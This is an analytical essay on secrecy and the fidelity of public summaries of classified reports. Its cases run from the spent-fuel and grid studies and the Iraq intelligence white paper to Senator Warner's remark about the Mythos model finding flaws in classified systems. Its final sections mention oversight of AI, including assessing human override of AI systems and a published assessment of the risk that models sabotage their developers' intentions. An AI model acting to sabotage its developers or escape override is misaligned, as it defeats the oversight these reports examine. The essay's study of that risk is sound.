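Some officials who had read the report suspected the Commission of suppressing embarrassing criticism, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Report challenges N-storage*. That suspicion is not well supported, because the published version includes a finding that the Commission's own secrecy was "hindering progress" on security. But the delay did help the Commission, because its rebuttal was public for 23 days before outsiders could compare it with the report.

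The dispute then ended within days. Two members of the House had written to the Commission about the delay, and newspapers had begun to cover it. According to a letter from Diaz (2005), the Commission gave the Academy the results of a new review on 29 March, staff from both sides met the next day, and they reached an agreement. The Academy published the report on 6 April. Congressman Ed Markey said in a statement from his office, *NRC Permits Release of Security Study on Nuclear Spent Fuel* (2005), that the Commission had finally withdrawn its "unreasonable objections". In May Diaz wrote that the published text contained the "vast majority" of the information in the draft he had received for review. The long delay therefore looks hard to justify, although a few small details could have been the dangerous ones. Diaz also promised faster reviews in future.

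The public version is 116 pages long and contains all the findings and recommendations of the classified report, some of them "slightly reworded", according to the committee's note to readers. Louis Lanzerotti, who chaired the 15-member committee, told Nuclear Engineering International that the public version leaves out classified information and *safeguards information*, a separate category for security details at nuclear plants. In the public version, the committee wrote that a successful attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and that a fire could release a large amount of radioactive material. It also described apparently inexpensive precautions, such as rearranging the fuel in the pool and installing water sprays.

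The published report also clarified the committee's view of dry casks. The committee judged that they had inherent security advantages for older fuel, but that the government needed more engineering and cost-benefit studies before deciding whether to move fuel sooner. Diaz had described a firmer finding, and The Spokesman-Review had reported that the committee wanted the government to speed up the transfer. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who had reviewed the study, had told Wald that it did not go nearly far enough in urging dry storage. The public text fits von Hippel's description better than Diaz's or the newspaper's. The rewording may have softened the finding, though, and only someone with access to both versions could rule that out.

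### The electric grid

The committee in the second dispute wrote its report for the public from the start. The Department of Homeland Security had asked the Academy how terrorists might attack the electric grid and how the country could limit the damage. The committee began work in autumn 2004 and gathered its information from public sources. It finished in autumn 2007 and intended to publish by the end of the year. Its chair, Granger Morgan, explains in the preface to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) that members were deliberately vague about some weaknesses to avoid giving attackers a "cookbook".

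The contract required the Academy to submit the report to the department for a security review. In August 2008, after long discussions, the department classified the whole report. It used the original classification authority of its undersecretary for science and technology, so it did not have to rely on any earlier secret document. (The National Academies' press release, *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), dates the decision to autumn 2007, but the report's foreword, by the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering, gives the later date and a more detailed chronology.)

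The Academy believed that the report contained nothing restricted, and asked for the formal guidance behind the department's decision. The department did not provide it. In August 2010 the Academy formally requested a new review. The department cleared the report in August 2012, except for several pages that remain available only to readers with clearances. The Academy published it on 14 November 2012, about five years after the committee had finished.

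The two presidents do not give the department's reasons in their foreword. The department's best argument would probably have been aggregation again. A list of the grid's weak points could help an attacker even if every item came from a public source, and the report singled out high-voltage transformers, which can take months or years to replace. This is an argument for withholding certain passages, but it is hard to see how it covers the committee's advice to stockpile smaller, movable transformers or to help cities plan for long blackouts.

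The department's reversal suggests that it had classified far too much in 2008, though its rules may also have changed since. The Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012) points to a government-wide review of classification guides under President Obama. By July 2012, a month before it cleared the grid report, the department had revised 45 of its 74 guides and cancelled 16. The Federation does not claim that the review led to the release.

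Section 15 did little to help the Academy during those five years. It required the Academy to publish the full text if nothing in the report was exempt, as the Academy believed, but the department considered everything secret, which would have left no material for an abbreviated version. A compromise would have required the department to identify the secret parts, and it did not provide the guidance that might have done so.

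The bar on using unpublished advice did not help either. The two presidents wrote that the report had already helped the department focus its research on a transformer that crews could install quickly after an attack. So the department appears to have used the report while keeping it from most of the utilities, states and cities that could also have acted on it, even though private companies own more than 90 percent of the grid. The department might have argued that this was lawful because the section sets no deadline, so the Academy had not failed to comply. If that argument is right, an agency can avoid the penalty for as long as it can delay publication.

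In the spent fuel case, too, the Commission already had an internal plan for addressing the recommendations on the day the public version came out, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC-NAS Reach Agreement on Spent Fuel Public Report* (2005). Congress had told the Commission to act as soon as possible, so it had good reason to start early. Making an agency wait to fix a security problem until the public could read about it would make little sense. But this also means that agencies are least likely to observe the bar when a report is urgent.

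By 2012, the grid report described the grid as it had been five years earlier. The presidents still considered its main findings "highly relevant", citing large blackouts in the American Southwest in 2011 and in India in 2012, but the Academy also planned a workshop on what had changed. Most of the report still applied after the delay because power grids change slowly, whereas most of a report on AI models would be out of date after five years.

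### Why one dispute lasted so much longer

Congress had asked for both the spent fuel study and a public text, so its members had a reason to press the Commission, and the Academy could take its own version to them. The grid committee's only customer was the department, which also decided what was secret.

How the committees wrote their reports probably also mattered. The spent fuel committee put its classified material in one report and then drafted a second for the public, so the argument was about what the public version could contain. The grid committee wrote only one report, and once the department had classified it, the Academy could only ask the department to reconsider.

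An Academies committee on AI alignment that worked under a government contract could end up like the grid committee, even if it read only published papers. It would be in a better position if Congress had asked for both the study and a public version. Even then, the contract or Congress would have to set a deadline for the security review, because section 15 does not set one.

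## Classified annexes in commission reports and reports to Congress

A classified annex is a secret supplement to a report that is otherwise written for the public. When the Department of Homeland Security cleared the Academies' report on the electric grid in 2012, it withheld only several pages. If the committee had put those pages in a classified annex in 2007, the department would have had a weaker case for classifying the rest.

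Editors who shorten a report for public release can cut the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in. Authors who plan for a classified annex have to write a main text that works without it. While drafting, they find out which conclusions they can't support in public, and can then look for open evidence or tell readers that the support is secret.

### The standard clause

Congress allows classified annexes with a stock sentence: a report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the U.S. Senate's intelligence committee reported in May, applies this sentence to reports on subjects including Ukraine, Israel and AI exports.

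In principle, the clause stops an agency from sending Congress an entirely secret report. But it does not limit the length of the annex or set a test for what belongs there. It also does not require the agency to state its conclusions in the main text or tell the public that an annex exists. An agency could probably comply with a bland two-page main text and a 200-page annex.

The usual readers of an annex are members of the committees that must receive the report by law, and committee staff with clearances. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but a committee's rules may restrict access for members who do not sit on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the report that accompanied that year's bill, describes who may read one of the committee's annexes. The annex goes to the President and to the appropriations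 committees of both chambers, and any senator may review it, subject to the rules of the Senate and the committee. It includes a schedule of spending for the intelligence agencies that "has the legal status of public law", although the public may not read it.

The clause does not by itself oblige anyone to publish the main text either. It governs the form in which an agency submits a report to Congress. The committee and the agency may each post an unclassified report, but neither has to, and it can stay in the committee's files indefinitely. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get the committee's copy, because the Act does not cover Congress. Anyone can request the agency's copy, but the agency may claim an exemption other than the one for classified information, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did when it blacked out JASON's plutonium summary. If Congress wants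 the public to have the report, it needs to add a sentence requiring publication.

### Missiles and the 28 pages

Four inquiries between 1998 and 2005 had to decide what to keep secret and how much the public text could prove without it. Writing a classified annex requires the same decisions, although none of these inquiries simply attached one to a finished public report.

Congress created a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former Defence Secretary, to assess the ballistic missile threat to the United States. On 15 July 1998 the commission delivered a secret report and published an executive summary of about 30 pages. The public text was therefore more like one of JASON's summaries than the main text of a report with an annex. Most of the intelligence on particular countries' programmes stayed in the secret report. The commission chose what to put in the summary, but under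 the ordinary rules the agencies that owned the intelligence decided what it could release.

The members concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to build the missiles. They added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several of those years. A 1995 intelligence estimate had put any new missile threat to the mainland at least 15 years away.

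The summary was long enough to show why the two answers differed. The commission assumed that a country could buy foreign help, hide its work and deploy a missile after very little testing, and a reader without a clearance could dispute each of those assumptions. When North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan less than seven weeks later, many people took it as confirmation. The forecast was much harder to test, because the five years ran from a decision and only secret intelligence could show whether either government had made one. Neither country had flown a missile of the necessary range by 2003, but that didn't prove the commission wrong.

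In December 2002, the House and Senate intelligence committees finished the report of their Joint Inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. A public version of more than 800 pages came out the following July, but the executive branch had withheld 28 pages, nearly all of a part on foreign support for the hijackers. President Bush defended the decision, arguing that release would reveal intelligence sources and methods. Senator Bob Graham, who had co-chaired the inquiry, wanted the pages released. So did 46 senators, who wrote to the President, and the government of Saudi Arabia, which press reports had identified as the pages' subject. The Senate did not use its own power to release classified information.

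The rest of the report still established a good deal about what the intelligence agencies had known and failed to share before the attacks. On foreign support, readers learned only that the inquiry had information, much of it unverified, suggesting specific sources of help for some of the hijackers. They could not tell which country the inquiry meant or how strong the evidence was.

Congress published the pages in July 2016 after a declassification review, with some passages still blacked out. They contained leads about people who had been in contact with the hijackers and might have had links to the Saudi government. The inquiry had also written that it had not tried to determine the significance of any such links. This caveat would have helped readers in 2003, when the published report left the pages blank.

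In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that it had found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior Saudi officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda. The public could not read the inquiry's leads until 12 years later. Some of the sources had presumably lost their value by 2016, so the release does not prove that publishing the pages in 2003 would have been harmless. The need to keep the inquiry's caveat secret is less clear.

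### Clearing chapters one at a time

Congress had told the 9/11 Commission to release public versions of its reports, but the executive branch still had to clear the text. To avoid publishing blank pages, the commission sent chapters to a team of government reviewers as its staff drafted them, rather than handing over a complete manuscript at the end.

Reviewers therefore had to object to a sentence while the authors could still reword it or find an open source for the same fact. Both sides also had practice, because the staff had been clearing shorter statements for the commission's public hearings since early 2004. The commission published its report on 22 July 2004 without redactions, and there was no classified version.

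The government withheld the underlying evidence, including the summary of the President's briefings and the interview transcripts that others were still asking it to release in 2026. The commission partly made up for this with more than 100 pages of notes, which cite secret documents by type and date. It also warned readers about its weakest evidence, the interrogations of captured al-Qaeda members, which supplied much of its account of the plot. It explained that the government had not let it question the prisoners or talk to their interrogators, so readers could discount those chapters accordingly.

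The method worked only while there was a commission to argue with reviewers. Its staff also wrote a study of aviation security, which was still under review when the commission closed in August 2004. The government released the study in January 2005 with passages blacked out. Early clearance may also lead authors who need every chapter to pass to soften a sentence before a reviewer asks, and outsiders can't see the change.

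President Bush appointed the last of the four bodies himself, in February 2004. He asked the commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Under his order, the commission reported to him, so he controlled the report's release. He published a version of about 600 pages on 31 March 2005, the day he received the report.

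The commissioners wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and examined the mistakes source by source. Analysts had relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who made up his account of mobile germ laboratories, and had mistaken aluminium rocket tubes for parts used to enrich uranium. On Iraq, a reader of the public version could follow the argument nearly as well as someone with a clearance.

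The commission kept its detailed findings about Iran and North Korea in the classified version of its report. It told the public that the intelligence agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programmes of many of the most dangerous governments. The secrecy was reasonable, because a list of the gaps in American intelligence would have helped those governments. But the withheld findings were about decisions that the United States still had to make, unlike the findings on Iraq, which was a past case.

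### The AI commission in court

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. It had 15 members, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair. Congress gave it a stronger version of the annex clause, which required its reports to be publicly available but allowed them to include a classified annex. The final report, published in March 2021, spends more than 700 pages on the commission's recommendations and the reasons for them, but readers cannot tell from it whether anything in an annex would weaken the case.

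The clause covered the commission's reports but not its meetings or working papers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quoted a commentator who complained that outsiders knew only that the members had met and were "not yet releasing any information about their recommendations". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit group, sued in 2019 after the commission ignored its Freedom of Information Act request for the commission's records, according to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019).

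The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply, but Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in December 2019. Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019) explains that he relied on the text of the 2019 defence act, where Congress called the commission an establishment of the executive branch. The commission was therefore an agency and had to process EPIC's requests.

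In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020), McFadden considered whether one body could be subject to both the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. He compared the situation to Janus, the Roman god who looks backward and forward, because people use the first Act to request existing records, while the second covers future meetings and papers. He saw no conflict and ruled on 1 June 2020 that both Acts applied. The commission counted as an advisory committee because its members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020).

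The commission filed a charter as an advisory committee, as FedScoop reported, and held its first public meeting on 20 July. By then it had given EPIC thousands of pages of records, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The two sides settled the case a year later. EPIC (2021) complained that the commission had done much of its work in secret before the rulings. The dates support this, since the first public meeting took place less than eight months before the final report.

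Neither ruling opened the annex, because both Acts leave properly classified information secret. The rulings did offer a view of how the commission reached its public conclusions, which can help a reader judge whether secret evidence is likely to have mattered. A future AI commission might not be treated the same way, because another judge would not have to follow a district court's decision, and Congress can exempt a commission from the Advisory Committee Act when creating it, as it did for the 9/11 Commission.

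### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The next important test of the annex clause on AI is due on 31 January 2027. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an unofficial copy of the provision, lists mostly senior officials and officers as members, with the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The committee is therefore a group of insiders assessing their own department's plans, rather than a body of cleared outside experts.

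Several of the committee's tasks are closely related to alignment. It must develop a policy for evaluating advanced systems and reducing their risks, and a strategy for overseeing them. As part of the strategy, it must assess whether humans will be able to override an AI system through technical or other controls. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, analyse the effects of using it in military networks, and study how adversaries might use it.

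The Deputy Secretary must send the findings to the defence committees of Congress in unclassified form and may add a classified annex. Congress also added a requirement missing from the standard clause: the Deputy Secretary "shall make available to the public the unclassified portion of the report". On paper, this is a firmer promise of publication than JASON or the missile commission had.

The publication requirement has two weaknesses. Congress set a January deadline for receiving the report but no deadline for releasing it to the public. All the section's requirements also end on 31 December 2027, so if the Deputy Secretary had not published the report by then, he could argue that the duty had expired.

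The Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act would help less with this committee than they did with the AI commission. Anyone may request the committee's records because the Pentagon is an agency, but the Pentagon could withhold drafts and advice as internal deliberation. The Advisory Committee Act does not cover a group made up wholly of federal employees. The committee could conceivably include someone from outside the government, because the Secretary of Defense may add representatives of "innovation centers", and Congress defined the innovation ecosystem to include companies and universities. If it did, a litigant like EPIC could argue that the Act applies.

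It is unclear whether the committee is working at all. Congress told the Pentagon to establish it by 1 April 2026, and Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defence authorization acts, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met. They note that the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and they estimate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The report could well contain little, even if nobody tries to hide anything.

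Congress could still change the dates. The usual place to do so would be the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, which the House passed by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described negotiations between the two chambers as still under way on 28 November. Until they agree on a final text, the January deadline stands as enacted.

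### AI clauses in the 2026 bills

The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 has a whole title on AI, and its drafters chose different degrees of secrecy for different subjects.

| Section | Subject | What the intelligence committees would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 701 | Sharing intelligence with AI companies about foreign threats | Unclassified report, optional classified annex |
| 702 | AI in intelligence used for lethal targeting | Unclassified report, optional classified annex |
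| 705 | New uses of AI that the agencies are considering | Classified report |
| 707 | How the agencies' AI could escalate a conflict by accident | Briefing |
| 708 | Hostile AI systems interacting with the agencies' own | Briefing |
| 709 | Risks of exporting AI technology | Unclassified assessment, optional classified annex |

None of these provisions requires publication. The reports on new uses would interest an alignment researcher most, because they must cover the risks the agencies foresee, the tests they have run and the tests they still need. Congress would receive these reports every 180 days, always in classified form, so there would be no unclassified main text to request. The briefings need not produce any public document, even though section 708 calls for experiments with frontier models.

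Section 704 of the U.S. Senate bill is more generous to outside researchers. The National Security Agency would have to offer academics and companies a place to test AI models. It could limit what they publish only as needed to protect classified information or a developer's proprietary information. But a developer could still regard an unflattering test result as proprietary.

The content of the defence bills is less certain while negotiations continue. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate committee versions include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. These could produce the kind of evidence that an alignment finding needs. Congress used the annex clause for a related purpose in last year's act, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice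 must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

### How findings migrate into the annex

An annex gives officials an easy way to remove a sentence they dislike from the main text. They need only argue that it is sensitive, whereas deleting it from the report would mean persuading the authors that it is wrong. They can also point out that Congress will still see it. Authors with a deadline have a reason to agree, because moving a paragraph is quicker than arguing over it. Each move may be defensible, but together they can leave the main text more reassuring than the full report. The ban on using classification to hide embarrassment is as hard to enforce here as it is elsewhere.

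The four older inquiries suggest that findings are not kept secret merely because they are embarrassing. The 9/11 Commission and the Iraq weapons commission both published findings that humiliated the agencies. What stayed secret usually concerned something still going on, such as relations with Saudi Arabia or the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But four cases are a small sample, and all of them were prominent and had the public's attention. Outsiders also can't count the findings that were moved into annexes they have never read.

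An alignment finding about a model in military use would be current and would describe a vulnerability, which is one of the categories an agency may classify. It could also be unwelcome. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Outsiders wrote the commission reports that embarrassed the agencies, but officials who answer to Hegseth will write the steering committee's report.

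Abolishing the annex would not solve this. If officials had to publish everything, they might leave out the worst findings, and Congress would not learn of them either. A written annex at least gives the committees something to ask about, and it may eventually be released, as the 28 pages were.

The steering committee's six tasks offer a rough way to tell ordinary secrecy from the migration of publishable material into the annex. Two of the tasks concern adversaries, and much of that material belongs in an annex. The other four are mainly about technology forecasts and the department's own plans, so most of the work on human override could appear in the main text without exposing a particular system. If the public portion discusses human override only in general terms, the committee may have done little work on it, or the work may be in the annex. The defence committees will be able to tell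 which, because they will have both texts.

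## Whether a public summary says what the secret report says

A congressional committee that receives both the public and secret versions of a report can compare them. *Fidelity* is how well the public version conveys the conclusions, confidence levels and dissents in the secret one. A public version can be faithful even if it leaves out most of the evidence.

A faithful summary can still be inaccurate, because it repeats any mistakes in the report. But it should also include any doubts stated in the report, which can warn readers that a mistake is possible.

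Someone with both texts could check four things:

- The conclusions are the same. The public text adds none, and omits none that would change a reader's view of the rest.
- The stated confidence is the same. If the authors wrote "we think it likely", the public text does not present the point as a fact.
- The dissents are still there. Readers learn what the dissenters disputed and, if possible, what expertise they had.
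- The scope of the evidence is the same. Readers learn roughly how much the authors had to go on, how recent it was and what they could not find out.

Confidence and scope are easy to mix up. A committee may be very sure of a conclusion based on two tests of a single AI model, and a reader who knows only that it was sure would probably assume it had done more testing.

### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

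In September 2002, as the Bush administration made its case for war, senators on the Intelligence Committee asked George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, for a national intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. An estimate is the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. It usually takes months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks and issued it in early October. Two days later, the CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. Congress was due to vote on the use of force a week after that.

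The public could not compare the two texts until July 2003, after the invasion, when the White House released the estimate's main judgements and a few other paragraphs. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia reprints these excerpts and underlines the words missing from the white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had both texts in full, devoted a section of its 511-page report of July 2004 to the differences.

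The conclusions in the white paper mostly matched those in the classified estimate. In both, the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The clearest exception concerned attacks on the United States. In the estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq could deliver biological agents by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives. In the white paper, the same sentence ends with the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that when the committee asked who had added those words, Tenet and Stu Cohen, the official who had overseen the estimate, "did not know and could not explain".

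The added words had some basis. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the part of the estimate that the White House released, includes a judgement that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on American soil if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival. But the agencies thought that Baghdad was holding back from such attacks "for now", and they had low confidence in their judgement of whether Saddam Hussein would order them. The white paper included the threat but left out the condition and the agencies' doubt.

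Senator Bob Graham noticed that something was missing from the public paper and asked for more of the secret estimate to be released. Tenet replied in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the CIA had deliberately left its judgements about Saddam's decision-making out of the public paper. He then declassified some of them. Graham could ask for this only because he knew what the secret text contained.

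The two texts differed much more in how sure the agencies sounded and how much they claimed to know. The estimate's wording is on the left, and the wording of the CIA's white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), is on the right.

| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" |
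| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs" | "specific information on many aspects of Iraq's WMD programs is yet to be uncovered" |

In the first row, the white paper states a judgement as fact. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had cut phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons". They expected the white paper to represent the view of the whole government, so "we" seemed out of place. That explains why they dropped "we", but they could have kept the verb by writing "the intelligence agencies judge".

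The other two rows are about scope. The agencies had admitted how little they could see, and the white paper replaced this with a statement about Iraqi concealment. Its phrase "yet to be uncovered" also implies that there was something to uncover. The agencies had begun their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile with "although we have little specific information", and gave a range from at least 100 metric tons to possibly 500. The white paper dropped the warning and replaced the range with "a few hundred metric tons".

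Three groups of specialists had disagreed with parts of the estimate:

- The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.
- The Energy Department's experts agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, but thought that the aluminium tubes it was buying were probably not part of it.
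- The Air Force's intelligence director did not accept that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents. He thought the small size of the new drone strongly suggested reconnaissance.

The white paper attributed the nuclear and drone claims to "most analysts" and did not name any of the dissenting agencies. A careful reader could tell that somebody disagreed, but might have assumed it was only a few individuals. The Senate committee pointed out that the Air Force dissent came from the agency with primary responsibility for the technical analysis of drones. President Bush mentioned Iraqi drones in a televised speech that October, as did Secretary of State Colin Powell at the United Nations the following February.

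### Why the two texts differed

The committee's vice-chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a greater threat from Iraq. He was nearly right. The white paper did add "probably" to the list of chemical agents that Iraq was making, and it was vaguer about when Iraq might build a bomb without foreign material ("the last half of the decade" instead of 2007 to 2009). But these changes are minor compared with the lost caveats.

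One explanation is that the white paper began as a separate document rather than a summary of the estimate. The National Security Council had asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before the senators requested the estimate, and officials later merged the draft with declassified parts of the estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compared a July draft with the published version. He found that the changes added or sharpened charges against Iraq and closely followed comments from a Pentagon policy office. He concluded that the CIA had rewritten the paper to suit the administration.

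The resemblance between the comments and the changes suggests pressure but does not prove that the comments caused the changes. Prados acknowledges that the Senate committee's 2004 report and the Silberman-Robb commission both found no politicisation. After a year of investigation, committee staff were still trying to establish how the differences had arisen. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) made its own comparison and described the result as misrepresentation by the intelligence agencies themselves. That description applies to what readers received, regardless of what the writers intended.

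Tenet gave the best defence of the omissions in his letter, where he said he did not want to give Saddam "a blueprint of our intelligence capabilities and shortcomings". If the agencies had admitted that they knew little about the chemical stockpile, Iraq would have learned that its concealment was working, or that the agencies had not noticed that the stockpile was gone. So the fourth check can conflict with a real need for secrecy. But Tenet's argument does not justify omitting the Air Force's opinion of a drone, and it certainly does not justify omitting the words "we judge". The agencies could also have said that their information was limited without saying on which points.

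A white paper more faithful to the classified estimate would still have misled the public about Iraq's weapons, because the estimate was wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee found the estimate's main judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. But people would have known before the vote that the stockpile figure was based on little specific information and that the government's own specialists disputed some of the evidence.

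The committee then needed the CIA's clearance to publish its comparison. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), news outlets reported that the CIA first proposed cutting half of the report, and the agency settled for 16 percent after a month of argument. The committee withheld some passages about the white paper from the CIA until publication day to avoid being "scooped or spun", so those passages were published blacked out, pending the agency's review. In June 2004, the CIA had also answered a request for the full estimate with 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text.

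### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a test of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before release.

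The claim was about what Mythos can do, not whether it pursues its developers' aims, so it was not an alignment finding. Someone ran a secret test, a general told a senator about it, and the senator repeated one sentence in public. An alignment finding could easily reach the public the same way.

The Economist quoted the sentence accurately on 14 June, but about a week later social media users were claiming the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test in which the agency reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

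Some news coverage added its own details. Joshi inferred that the testers had paired Mythos with other tools, and Tom's Hardware reported this as fact. The International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the model had penetrated nearly every system "it was tested against". Warner's quoted words don't include that limit. The limit is a sensible guess, since the NSA is unlikely to have tested every classified system in the country, but it makes the claim much smaller.

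The most useful first-hand account came from an unnamed American official in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing, the company's scheme for using Mythos to help secure critical software. The official also said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time.

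Finding a weakness in a system is different from breaking into it. The official may have been narrowing a claim that Warner or Rudd had overstated, or the two accounts may describe different stages of the same test. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the NSA has not published its results. Outsiders don't know whether there is a written report, or whether the meaning changed when the testers briefed Rudd, when Rudd spoke to Warner, or when Warner spoke at the hearing.

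Other evidence suggests that Mythos is good at this kind of work. Britain's AI Security Institute judged it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). But more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They were objecting to its order, issued the day after the hearing, that Anthropic keep its newest models from foreign nationals. No public evidence shows whether the test contributed to the order.

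### What a written summary would have needed

A short official summary could have settled most of this without describing any techniques. Its main conclusion would have had to specify whether Mythos found weaknesses, gained access, or did both, and whether it worked alone or people directed it. The summary would also have had to include its authors' confidence that the result would hold outside the test. If Anthropic or the people who run the systems disputed the result, the summary should have included that too.

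Describing the scope of the finding would have taken more care. Readers needed to know which version of Mythos the agency used, since Anthropic had released a preview in April and a newer model in June. They also needed to know what share of the tested systems "almost all" meant, how the testers chose those systems, and what access and tools the testers started with. A comparison with a skilled human team or an older model would also have helped, because "in hours" is alarming only if either would have needed much longer.

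The core of such a summary, with invented details, might read: "In an authorised test, our staff used Mythos and standard tools to examine a sample of classified systems. Within a day they found serious weaknesses in most of them, but did not try to gain access through those weaknesses. Last year a team without Mythos found fewer weaknesses in three weeks."

The NSA would have had good reason to withhold the names of the systems and the nature of the flaws, at least until it had repaired them. It might also have wanted to hide the number of systems, and could then have written "most of a sample". Readers of such a short summary would still have had to trust the agency, but they would have known what claim they were taking on trust, and Warner could have quoted it.

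### METR and the redacted risk report

An *attestation* is a signed statement in which someone who has read both the secret report and the public summary states whether the summary is faithful. In the 2009 dispute over JASON's warhead summary, an attester could have told the public whether "similar methods" had the same meaning in the classified report that readers had assumed.

Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, though the secrets were its own commercial ones rather than a government's. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Their alignment finding was that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic removed some passages before publishing the report on 28 October. On the same day it released two reviews,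 one by its own staff and one by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had both the complete report and the redacted version, an unredacted draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. They also asked for written answers and interviews with employees.

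Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the cuts were small and covered technical matters, such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. It said that the public version marks every cut where it occurs. It also agreed that the hidden material was commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and that the balance was reasonable.

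METR's answer on whether the redactions mattered was the most valuable to outsiders, who can see where a passage is missing but not whether the argument depends on it or is contradicted by it. METR could read the argument with and without the cuts. It identified one group of redactions that mattered to its assessment: estimates of how much more *effective compute* had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. (Effective compute measures training effort and also counts improvements in algorithms.) This information helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability and to show that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1.

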